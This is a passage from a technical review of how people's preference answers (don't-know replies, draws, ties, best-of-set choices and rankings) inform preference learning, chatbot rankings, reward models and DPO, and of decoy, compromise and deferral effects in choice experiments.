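The learner that used don't-know answers brought the weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is few enough to ask a real person. Dropping those answers did worst, partly because they were not a random sample. The people who still named a winner on a difficult pair did not follow the formula that the learner assumed. Raising the thresholds to 0.6 made dropping much worse, with an error of 0.62, compared with 0.012 when the learner used the don't-know answers.

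More surprisingly, indecisive answers also beat ideal forced answers. An indecisive answer places the weights near a boundary, and so limits them from both sides. A forced choice between two nearly equal options depends largely on noise, so it reveals little about the weights. Forced answers did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were indecisive about most pairs. Flanigan and Si consider ideal forced answers least plausible at those thresholds, because people would have to resolve extreme indecision with well-behaved random noise.

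Asking people to say whether they were conflicted or indifferent barely sped up learning. A single "can't decide" button is therefore enough for estimating weights in this setting, although a designer might still want to know when a compromise such as C would help. The learner was also almost as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds as when it was given them in advance.

The main limitation is that the simulated people report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may also answer "don't know" to avoid effort. In 20 interviews about who should receive a kidney, each covering three comparisons, they found hesitation or similar signs of indecision at least once in 18. This shows that people experience indecision, but not that they would report it only when they are undecided. Flanigan and Si also say that the advantage may be smaller when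 the questions are random, because their learner chose questions to get a mixture of decisive and indecisive answers.

### When a draw describes the prompt

Results from chatbot rankings seem to show the opposite. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ignoring draws made rankings better at predicting later votes. They used votes from 106,000 contests between text chatbots, 24,000 between search agents and 30,000 between models that also process images. In each of these three sets, between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

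Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems that normally move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. They went through the contests in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates after draws, prediction accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The gains were small, and accuracy remained modest. On the search contests, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

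Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gains did not come from using less data. Tang and colleagues still counted draws when they measured accuracy, and predictions of draws improved too.

They attribute many draws to the prompt. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If a visitor asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a weak one will both say Paris. The visitor is right to call the answers equal, but the vote provides almost no evidence about which chatbot is better in general.

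Splitting such draws evenly between the models can underestimate the difference between them. Suppose 30% of prompts are so easy that every contest on them is a draw, and the stronger model wins 70% of contests on the rest. Splitting the draws gives it 64% of the votes and a Bradley–Terry difference of 0.58. Dropping them gives it 70% and a difference of 0.85, which is correct for the prompts that can separate the models.

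Both findings can hold because the studies address different problems. Flanigan and Si's learner estimates one person's weights, and it uses the features of the options that the person could not decide between. The rating systems estimate a model's general quality from only which two models took part and how the visitor voted. The studies also tested different alternatives to dropping don't-know answers or draws. Flanigan and Si gave indecision its own probability, whereas most of the systems that Tang and colleagues tested treat a draw as a sign of equal ability. The exception is TrueSkill, which has a built-in margin for draws and gained least from ignoring them.

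#### Whether close models tie more often

Tang and colleagues also report little relation between the difference in two models' ratings and how often they drew. Draws were less common only in the most unequal tenth of contests, by 4–11%. In contrast, Lee found that ties in Chatbot Arena were more common when the margin between two models was smaller. Across pairs of models with at least 200 votes that named a winner, the median tie rate was 11.4%. Among pairs with a margin of 0.1 or less it was 21.1%, and the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575.

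Lee measured closeness from the votes on each pair and included only pairs with many votes, while Tang and colleagues measured it from the models' overall ratings and included every contest. A flat pattern is also weaker evidence against the Rao–Kupper model than it looks. If evenly matched models draw 35% of the time, Rao–Kupper predicts draws 33% of the time for models 100 Elo points apart and 26% for models 200 points apart. It would therefore predict only a small fall if most contests were between models of similar strength.

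The definition of a draw could matter too. In the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, ties and "both are bad" votes made up about 36% of the total, which is within the range that Tang and colleagues report for draws. If their draws include both, they mix easy prompts that both models answered well with hard ones that both answered badly. Either way, a ranking that accounted for prompt difficulty, as Tang and colleagues recommend, could use the informative draws without being distorted by the rest.

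### Ties in reward models and direct preference optimisation

A draw on an easy prompt is still useful for training a reward model, because the model should learn to give similar scores to two responses that both answer Paris. But developers have often left such pairs out. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses before training with DPO, and Qwen2, whose developers used only the best and worst of several responses.

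Two studies from autumn 2024 tried to use the ties instead. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) replaced the Bradley–Terry model with a version that allows ties and reported better preference modelling. They left it to future work to seek larger gains from datasets in which people had labelled the ties.

Chen, Yang and colleagues built Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The two translations with the most different scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They assumed that equally good responses would tie half the time, which corresponds to a Rao–Kupper threshold of 1.1.

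Adding the tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO worse, but not the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions. They performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while changing the original model less. Developers often want smaller changes because a model that moves far from its starting point can lose other abilities.

The new versions were also better at recognising ties. On new translation pairs, half of which were ties, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear pairs but 33% of the ties. It predicted a near-certain winner for most tied pairs. The Rao–Kupper version identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

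These results are weaker evidence for using ties than they seem. Dropping the tied pairs gave equally good translations and summaries, so including them only helped the model stay close to the original and recognise ties. The ties came from automatic scores, not from people who declined to choose. When Chen, Yang and colleagues gave tied pairs to ordinary DPO, they labelled the response with the slightly higher score as the winner, so they compared the new formulas with a forced choice but not with the split labels that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

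The formulas differ from split labels in how strongly a tie pulls two scores together. When the scores differ by 2, the pull is 0.38 with a split label, 0.68 under Rao–Kupper with a threshold of 1, and 0.24 under Davidson with the matching value of ν. A developer who suspects that many ties come from inattentive annotators might therefore prefer Davidson's model, since each mistaken tie would distort the scores less.

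Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, extend the idea to answers that a language model never gives explicitly. A language model compares two items, such as cover letters, and describes the features on which they differ. If it doesn't mention a feature, the researchers take this as a sign that the items are similar on it. They model the chance of silence about feature k as

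$$P(\text{silent}) = 1 - \sigma\big(\ln(2 \cosh \Delta) + \gamma_k\big)$$

where Δ is the difference between the items' scores on that feature and $\gamma_k$ reflects how readily the language model mentions it. This simplifies to Davidson's formula for a tie, with d = 2Δ and $\nu = e^{-\gamma_k}$. Because each feature has its own $\gamma_k$, a feature that the language model seldom mentions does not automatically look like one on which all the items are equal.

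Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters. It recovered all 16 features they had planted, while a language model that read all the letters at once found 13. The researchers did not test a version that ignored the silences, so it is unclear how much the silences contributed.

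## What choosing the best of a set reveals

A best-of-set query allows more replies by offering more options, whereas a don't-know answer adds a third reply to a comparison of two options. If a user picks the best of four explanations, the choice shows the user's preference in three of the six pairs, because the user prefers that explanation to each of the others. If the user also names the worst, the learner knows the preference in five pairs, and only the order of the middle two remains unknown.

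| Answer about four options | Possible answers | Pairs settled | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best | 4 | 3 of 6 | 2 |
| The best and the worst | 12 | 5 of 6 | 3.6 |
| A full ranking | 24 | 6 of 6 | 4.6 |

A single choice settles a smaller share of the pairs as the set grows. A customer who picks one of eight flavours of ice cream settles 7 of the 28 pairs. Naming the worst flavour too would bring the total to 13.

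The choice doesn't rank the rejected options, but a utility model sometimes determines their order. In the running example, a user who picks A from A, B and C has w above 0.7, which puts B's utility below 0.3, so C must come second. Only a choice of C leaves the order of the other two unknown. Asking for a full ranking therefore adds 1 bit when the user picks C, which happens 40% of the time, and nothing otherwise. For users who make no mistakes, this raises the gain from 1.57 to 1.97 bits.

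### The Luce and Plackett–Luce models

The Luce model, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, extends the Bradley–Terry model to sets of any size. The chance that a user picks option i from a set S is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u(i)}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u(j)}}$$

For a user with w = 0.8, multiplying the utilities by 5 gives 4 for A, 3.5 for C and 1 for B. The exponentials of these values are 54.6, 33.1 and 2.7, which add up to 90.4. The user therefore picks A 60% of the time, C 37% and B 3%.

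The formula satisfies Luce's choice axiom, so this user is 20 times as likely to pick A as B, with or without C. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It makes the model easy to fit, but people's choices do not always satisfy it.

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. The user picks the best option, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. If σ(1) is the option in first place, σ(2) the one in second place and so on, the chance of a ranking of k options is

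$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{u(\sigma(i))}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{u(\sigma(j))}}$$

The user gives the order A, C, B by first picking A, which has a 60% chance, and then picking C over B, which has a 92% chance, so the order has a 56% chance overall. The order C, A, B has a 35% chance, and the other four orders share the remaining 9%. The model assumes that people choose between the last two options as carefully as they made their first choice, which a tired annotator may not do.

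### Splitting one choice into pairs

A learner whose software handles pairs can record the choice of C from A, B and C as two entries, "C over A" and "C over B". Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, describe this technique, known as rank-breaking, and note that it treats each comparison as independent. The two entries are not independent, because they come from one choice. If the three options are equally good, C wins half of its contests with A and half with B, so it would win two independent contests a quarter of the time. But a user picks C from the three a third of the time. Whatever put C ahead of A at that moment, such as a good opening sentence, also helped it against B.

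Under the Luce model, splitting a choice does not bias the estimated utilities. When the user in the example picks either A or B from the three options, the pick is A 95% of the time, just as in a direct comparison. The damage is to the learner's confidence. To measure it, we need the Fisher information, which describes how strongly the chances of the answers respond to small changes in the utilities. Doubling the information halves the variance of a good estimate. For a Luce choice, the information about one option's utility is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking it. Adding this up over the set gives the total, or trace:

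$$\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

If k options have nearly equal utilities, each p is about 1/k and the total is about (k − 1)/k. That is 0.5 for a pair and 0.9 for a best-of-ten choice. A learner that treats the best-of-ten choice as nine independent pairs would count 4.5, five times the correct total, and might stop asking questions far too early.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the same issue for full rankings by comparing two methods. One fits the Plackett–Luce formula to the whole ranking of K options. The other splits the ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits Bradley–Terry to those. They proved that the whole-ranking method is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that its estimates have less error when there is enough data.

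OpenAI used the splitting method to train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. Annotators ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine outputs produces 36 pairs, but if the outputs are nearly equal in quality, the Plackett–Luce model implies that the ranking has only as much Fisher information as about 12 independent comparisons.

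Splitting an answer into pairs inflates confidence much more than it reduces accuracy. For nearly equal options, the pairwise fit uses about 96% of the information in a ranking of three and 88% in a ranking of nine. A developer who only wants a reward model's scores may accept that loss. A learner that uses its remaining uncertainty to choose the next question should fit the whole answer, or at least give the pairs less weight.

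### Whether larger sets find the best option sooner

A best-of-ten choice can carry up to 3.3 bits and a pair only 1, which suggests that a learner should need far fewer queries with the larger set. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, showed that this need not happen. Their learner has n options and can show any k of them at a time. It has to find a near-best option, meaning one that would win against the true best at least a share 1/2 − ε of the time, and it may fail with probability at most δ. If the learner sees only the winner of each set, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to

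$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

The set size k does not appear in this formula. Saha and Gopalan explain that in a larger set, more options compete for the single top place, which cancels the benefit of testing more of them at once.

Suppose a learner has 100 nearly equal options and compares one of them, the reference, with the other 99. It has to show 99 different pairs, or only 11 different sets of ten if every set contains the reference. But a set reveals how the reference compares with a particular rival only when one of the two wins, which happens a fifth of the time, so the learner has to show each set five times as often as it would show a pair. This repetition cancels much of the saving from having fewer sets. The learner needs 55 rounds with sets for every 99 with pairs, a saving of a factor of 1.8.

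The Fisher information gives the same factor, since 0.9 is 1.8 times 0.5. The total approaches 1 as the set grows, so when options are nearly equal, a choice from a set gives less than twice as much information as a choice from a pair, however large the set. Saha and Gopalan's formula omits constant factors, so it doesn't show this gain.

#### Why the ceiling in bits is so much higher

The ceiling of $\log_2 k$ bits is the capacity of an error-free channel, so it assumes that the user reliably recognises the best option. Under the Luce model, the choice is mostly random when the options have nearly equal utilities. If the learner believes that the utilities vary around a common value with a standard deviation of 0.3, a pair gives about 0.03 bits and a best-of-ten choice about 0.06. The larger set gives more information, but less than twice as much, and both queries are far below their ceilings.

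Adding an option can reduce the information gain. With the utilities in the running example multiplied by 5, a Bradley–Terry user choosing between A and B gives 0.54 bits. If the learner adds C and the user follows the Luce model, the gain falls to 0.41 bits, although without errors it would have risen from 1 bit to 1.57. C is often close in utility to the best of the other two, so the user names the true best only 61% of the time, compared with 86% for the pair. With the utilities multiplied by 20, users make far fewer mistakes, and the best-of-three query gives 1.10 bits, compared with 0.88 for the pair.

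Choosing from large sets takes far fewer queries when one option stands out. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019), Saha and Gopalan replaced the worst-case analysis with one that depends on the actual utilities. They write the Luce formula with strengths, $\theta_i = e^{u(i)}$, scaled so that the best option has strength 1. The number of queries can fall by a factor of about k, the set size, if all the other strengths are near 0, but this reduction disappears if they are near 1.

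Suppose the best option has a strength of 1 and nine others have 0.01 each. The result of comparing the best option with one of the others is predictable, so it provides only 0.02 units of Fisher information. A best-of-ten choice provides 0.16, as much as eight such comparisons, because one answer can show that the best option beats all nine others. Whether a set has a standout option is unknown in advance, but early answers will suggest it.

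#### What more places in the ranking add

Asking users for more of their ranking is the more dependable way to learn faster. Saha and Gopalan proved that if users rank their top m options in each set, the number of queries needed to find a near-best option falls by about a factor of m. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, they found the same pattern for the harder task of ordering all n options. Seeing only the winners of larger sets gave essentially no improvement over pairs, but having users rank their top m again cut the number of queries by about a factor of m.

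Each place after the first in a ranking is another choice, from a set with one fewer option. So ranking the top three of ten nearly equal options provides 2.66 units of Fisher information, almost three times the 0.9 from choosing only the best.

With four nearly equal options, choosing the best gives as much information as 1.5 paired comparisons, choosing the best and worst gives as much as 3.6, and ranking all four gives as much as 3.8. Under this model, naming the worst as well as the best is nearly as informative as a full ranking, and the user doesn't have to order the middle two. However, if ranking the top five takes five times as long as picking the best, ranking saves the user no time.

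### What sets can show about a divided population

Larger sets have a different advantage when each person answers only once and the goal is to learn how preferences vary across people. Suppose half of all users want the longest explanation and the other half want the shortest. Votes between any two lengths would split 50–50, just as they would if nobody cared about length and everyone guessed. One comparison per person therefore cannot distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

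Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with an example in which half the users have weights β and the other half have weights −β. If the first group prefers x to y with probability σ(d), the second does so with probability σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). The average probability across all users is therefore one half for every pair and every β.

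Adding a medium-length explanation distinguishes the divided population from the indifferent one. Suppose the lengths are −1, 0 and 1, and the weight on length is 3 for half of the divided population and −3 for the other half. Under the Luce model, only 5% of this population picks the medium explanation, because most users prefer one of the extremes. A third of the indifferent population picks it.

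#### The conditions for recovering the whole mix

The general result is that one choice per person, from sets of at least three, can determine the entire distribution of weights. Chidambaram and colleagues take the theorem from a 2012 paper by the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. It requires the following:

- Each person has a linear utility over known features and chooses by the Luce formula.
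- The distribution of weights across people does not have extremely heavy tails. (Its moments must be finite and satisfy the Carleman condition, which common distributions such as the normal do.)
- The features can take every value in some region around zero.
- The options shown to a person do not depend on that person's weights.

These conditions are more demanding than they look. A feature that is either present or absent, such as a diagram in an explanation, does not vary continuously. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so what they see may well depend on what they care about. "Determine" here also assumes an unlimited number of people, and the theorem does not establish how many a real study would need.

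Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user gave one answer, choosing from two or three phrases. An algorithm then alternated between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. The theory predicted that a third option would help with the two opposite personalities. For them, the best of these models predicted preferences correctly 52% and 55% of the time after training on pairs, and 58% for both after training on choices from three. For the remaining personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models trained on much more data with the true types reached 76% and 77% for the opposite pair, so the third option closed only a small part of the gap.

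#### Correlated utilities

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2026), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the Luce formula. They assume that the utilities of the options follow a joint normal distribution across people, so people who like one film can be more likely to enjoy its sequel. Pairwise choices cannot determine these correlations. For example, if all the films have the same average utility, people split 50–50 on every pair whatever the correlations are.

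Best-of-three choices can determine both the averages and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary origin and scale. Simple subtraction helps to explain why. Suppose 60% of people prefer C to B, and 45% pick C from A, B and C. The other 15% prefer C to B but did not pick C, so they must have picked A, and their order is A, C, B. The learner now knows how common that ranking is without asking anyone to rank the options they didn't pick.

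The number of answers needed grows with the square of the number of options, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. Their method also needs every ordering of any three options to occur with at least some minimum frequency. If nobody ever ranks a particular film last, the answers may reveal little about how its utility varies.

On artificial data with strong correlations and equal averages, a model trained on pairs predicted a user's next preference 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while one trained on best-of-three choices reached 79%. The advantage was much smaller on real data. On a Japanese dataset in which everyone ranked the same types of sushi, accuracy was 65% with pairs, 68% with best-of-three choices, and 66% with a plain Luce model. On film ratings, the best-of-three model was about as accurate as the plain Luce model. The researchers constructed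 the choices from existing rankings and ratings, so the results do not include any extra mistakes people might make when choosing from three.

Correlations can matter more for choosing a menu than for predicting the next answer. The plain model's best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, both popular. The best-of-three model's menu had sea urchin instead of fatty tuna. Sea urchin is divisive, but it appealed to people who were less keen on tuna, so more people in the test data had their favourite on the menu.

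#### Other ways to separate people

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many sufficiently varied pairs from one person can determine that person's weights. The claim in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a review of preference learning, that rankings of three or more responses are necessary for identifying a mixed population is therefore too strong. The number of different pairs has to be at least the number of features, which is manageable for the six numbers in the heart-transplant study but not for a reward model with thousands of features.

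Asking the same person a question more than once, as Saravanan and colleagues do, can also help. They score a reply as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, and measure persistent disagreement as the variance, across people, of each person's average score. They prove that this variance is twice the gap between how often two people's replies differ and how often one person's two replies differ. In the divided population above, two people comparing the long and medium explanations disagree 50% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different replies only 9% of the time. However, the method measures disagreement about only that pair, whereas, by the theorem, choices from three determine the full distribution of weights.

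When we can't tell who made each comparison, pairwise comparisons can even give the wrong average. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility and the other 30% prefer B by 5. Under Bradley–Terry, A wins 51% of the votes, although B's average utility is higher by 0.8. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous pairs cannot in general reveal the average utility, and that DPO instead follows the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win against the alternatives. The earlier result that one comparison per person is enough to find the highest average relied on linear utilities.

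Choices from sets have limits of their own. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) proves that without a formula for the utilities, even choices from sets of every size cannot always recover the mix of rankings in a population. An example with four cities shows the problem:

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | Rome, Paris, Oslo, Bonn | Paris, Rome, Bonn, Oslo |
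| Population 2 | Rome, Paris, Bonn, Oslo | Paris, Rome, Oslo, Bonn |

If a set contains both Rome and Paris, each gets half the votes in either population. If it contains only one of them, that city gets every vote. If it contains only Oslo and Bonn, the votes split evenly. The two populations therefore give identical results for every set. Asking for the best and worst of all four would distinguish them, because people who put Rome first put Bonn last in population 1 and Oslo last in population 2.

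### Ties within a set

A user may find two of the options equally good and both better than the rest. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend Davidson's model of ties to this case. The user can name any group T of t options as joint winners, with a probability proportional to

$$\delta_t \Big(\prod_{i \in T} \theta_i\Big)^{1/t}$$

where θ is again the strength $e^u$. The parameter $\delta_1$ is 1, $\delta_2$ sets how common two-way ties are, $\delta_3$ does the same for three-way ties, and so on. With three options there are seven possible answers: three outright winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. Allowing ties therefore raises the ceiling from 1.58 to 2.81 bits.

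The Luce formula still holds among answers with an outright winner, so dropping the ties does not bias the estimates, as with Davidson's model for pairs. When every pair of options appears together equally often in sets of three, the estimates rank the options in the same order as a points table that gives 6 points for an outright win, 3 to each option in a two-way tie and 2 to each in a three-way tie.

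The model can produce strange ties, because the weight of a tie depends only on the options in it. If $\delta_2$ is 0.5 and three-way ties are ruled out, the user with w = 0.8 and utilities multiplied by 5 calls A and C joint winners 17% of the time, which is plausible since their utilities are 4 and 3.5. But the user also calls A and B joint winners 5% of the time, even though C is much better than B. The number of possible answers also grows quickly with the size of the set, reaching 1,023 with ten options. A designer could limit ties to two options, which would leave 55 answers.

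## How the options on offer change the choice

Under the Luce formula, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else the set contains. A learner relies on this when it uses choices of the best of A, B and C to predict a choice between A and B alone. If the other options shift the odds, the learner will treat an effect of the set as a preference of the user.

### Similar options split their supporters

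In a standard counterexample from transport economics, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Nobody cares about the colour, so the drivers keep driving and the bus passengers split between the two buses.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, according to the Luce formula | 33% | 33% | 33% |
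| After, in fact | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The formula keeps the odds between car and red bus even, so it predicts that a third of the drivers will give up their cars when a bus of another colour is added. A learner that sees only the last row, where twice as many people pick the car as the red bus, makes the opposite mistake. It infers a utility difference of ln 2, or 0.69, although people would pick the two equally often in a direct comparison.

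Generated text can easily cause the same problem. Suppose half of users like short explanations and half like thorough ones, and a set contains one short explanation and three thorough ones that differ only in wording. The short one gets 50% of the picks, and each thorough one gets about 17%. A learner using the Luce formula scores the short one 1.1 higher than each of the others, although the two styles are equally popular.

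### The attraction effect

Adding an option can also make a similar one more popular. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between cars, beers, restaurants and other products, each described by two numbers. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a beer that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. This decoy is clearly worse than the first beer but cheaper than the second. Students picked decoys only about 2% of the time.

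Adding a decoy raised the share of students who chose the option that beat it by about 9 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without decoys, the difference was only 3 points, 56% against 53%. Huber and colleagues think many of them repeated their earlier answers.

This attraction effect violates regularity, a weaker rule than Luce's, under which adding an option cannot raise the chance of picking another. Adding the blue bus draws passengers from the red bus but doesn't lead more people to drive, so it violates Luce's rule but not regularity.

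One explanation is that the decoy stretches the range of quality ratings, which makes the second beer's 20-point advantage look smaller. If so, a decoy rated 30 should work better than one rated 40, but across the products the more extreme decoys worked no better. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, suggests instead that the decoy gives people a reason they can defend for their choice, since one option is plainly better than the decoy. In an experiment with 372 students, the effect was stronger among those who expected to justify their choices to the class. It might also be stronger among annotators who know that someone will review their labels.

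Simonson's results for cars show how badly a decoy can mislead a learner. One car scored 83 for ride quality and got 24 miles per gallon, and the other scored 73 and got 33.

| Set | Comfortable car | Economical car | Economical car's lead in utility under the Luce formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two cars | 39% | 61% | 0.45 |
| With a decoy worse than the comfortable car | 62% | 33% | −0.63 |
| With a decoy worse than the economical car | 23% | 76% | 1.20 |

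Each randomly assigned group of students saw a different set, so the groups' tastes should have been about the same. A learner given only the second row would get the majority preference between the two cars backwards.

In the running example, an explanation with features (0.9, 0) would be a decoy for A. If a user with w = 0.45 picks A because it is plainly better than the decoy, a learner that assumes error-free answers rules out the true weight. A user who never makes mistakes would never pick the decoy, so including it adds no information. A learner that designs its own options therefore has no reason to include one, but a learner that draws options at random from a list will include decoys by accident.

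#### When the effect disappears

The attraction effect seems to depend on describing options by numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. None showed an attraction effect. The share of people choosing the option that the decoy resembled rose in three studies, by at most 5 points, and fell in 14, partly because some people picked the decoy. For example, adding a bottle of "Duck Fart Spring Water" reduced the share choosing an ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%.

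The effect of adding a worse option can depend on how the same information is presented. In one study, 507 people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy that was worse than the risky one. When the chances of winning appeared as percentages, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. A second study with 791 people showed the same pattern.

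Frederick and colleagues knew of only five earlier studies that had found the effect with more realistic options, and they could not replicate any of them. Decoys are therefore a serious concern for conjoint surveys, and would be for a best-of-set version of the heart-transplant questions, where each policy is a row of numbers. They are probably a smaller concern when people watch robot movements or read whole responses from a language model.

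### The compromise effect

People also tend to favour an option when it is in the middle of a set. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) reports that 106 people split evenly when choosing between a $170 camera and a better one at $240. Another 115 people could also choose a still better camera at $470. Of these, 57% chose the $240 camera, which was now the middle option, and the rest split about equally between the other two. Everyone had looked at all the cameras beforehand, so adding the third option gave them no new information about the market.

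The odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest one rose from 1 to about 2.7. A learner using the Luce formula would infer that the second group cared more about quality.

Simonson tested the effect by varying which options students saw. Students saw three adjacent calculators from a range of five, which ran from few functions and a low risk of repair to many functions and a high risk. The calculator with 16 functions got 48% of choices when it was in the middle of the set and 26% when it was at the end. Across five kinds of product, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases.

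Being in the middle helped an option even when students could not buy one of the options beside it. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% risk. When the page also listed an unavailable 10-hour battery, which put the 12-hour one in the middle, 66% chose the 12-hour one. When it listed an unavailable 16-hour battery instead, 40% did. Out-of-stock options could therefore still influence answers even if they are greyed out.

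C is the middle option in the running example. Simonson estimated from his data that being in the middle added 0.63 units of utility in a Luce-type formula. With the utilities multiplied by 5, a user with w = 0.8 would normally pick A 60% of the time and C 37%. Adding 0.63 to C's utility changes this to 46% for A and 52% for C. Because the user now usually picks the compromise, the learner would estimate that w is closer to 0.5 than it is. The risk is greatest for a learner that designs its own sets, because it would include a balanced option like C to make the three answers about equally likely.

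### When people can decline to choose

So far, people have had to pick one of the items. A best-of-set query can also include "none of these" or "decide later", and the items in the set can influence how often people choose that answer.

*Choice under Conflict*, a 1992 paper by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, argued that people put off a decision when they have no clear reason to prefer one option. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine a one-day sale of CD players.

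| Players on sale | Students | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 121 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony at $99, top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169 | 124 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 62 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding the better Aiwa raised the share who waited from 34% to 46%, which violates regularity. If the Aiwa had only attracted people who would have bought the Sony, that share would have stayed at 34%. A learner that takes "wait" to mean that neither player is good enough would wrongly infer that the Sony had become a worse buy.

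Seeing the second player might have led people to think that better deals were available elsewhere. Tversky and Shafir therefore ran another test with real rewards and no option to wait for more information. They let 80 students trade $1.50 for a prize. Some were offered a metal pen, and the others could choose between that pen and a pair of plastic ones. Of those offered only the metal pen, 75% gave up the money, compared with 47% of those offered the choice.

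Later evidence is much less favourable. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reanalysed published data and ran 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants. They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. Simonson had co-written the 1993 review that presented the CD-player and pen results as evidence for reason-based choice. A learner should therefore not use the number of people who decline as a measure of how conflicted they are.

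In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found that letting people decline to choose weakened the compromise effect and strengthened the attraction effect. They explain that some people pick the middle option to avoid a difficult decision, and declining is another way to avoid it. An option that clearly beats a decoy is easy to justify, so the people who would pick it have less need to decline.

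#### Whether unforced choices are more consistent

A person with a stable ranking never picks x over y in one set and y over x in another. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested whether people reverse their choices less often when they can decline to choose. Their main analysis covered 282 people, each offered all 26 possible sets of two or more headsets from five models. One group had to choose every time. The other could defer, which cost £1 or 50p if the researchers later drew that set and the person won a headset.

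Of the 128 people who had to choose, 57% never reversed a choice, compared with 71% of the 154 who could defer. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers pooled their two experiments, but not in either one alone.

People who defer also make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have been consistent on the same sets. This removed most of the gap, leaving 57% for the group forced to choose and 61% for the group allowed to defer. A further experiment with lotteries found no overall difference.

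Being able to defer may improve consistency only for people who find decisions hard. Among the third of participants who scored highest on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, 47% were fully consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%.

### More options and more errors

Larger sets can also make people less careful. Researchers who run conjoint surveys and other choice experiments measure this by multiplying the utilities in the Luce formula by a scale that depends on the size of the set, where a smaller scale means more random choices. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, found that choices first became more consistent as options were added, possibly because a slightly larger set is more likely to contain something the person clearly wants. Beyond a certain point,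 adding options made choices less consistent. The best size also depends on how many questions people have to answer, so Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, varied both the number of options per set and the number of sets.

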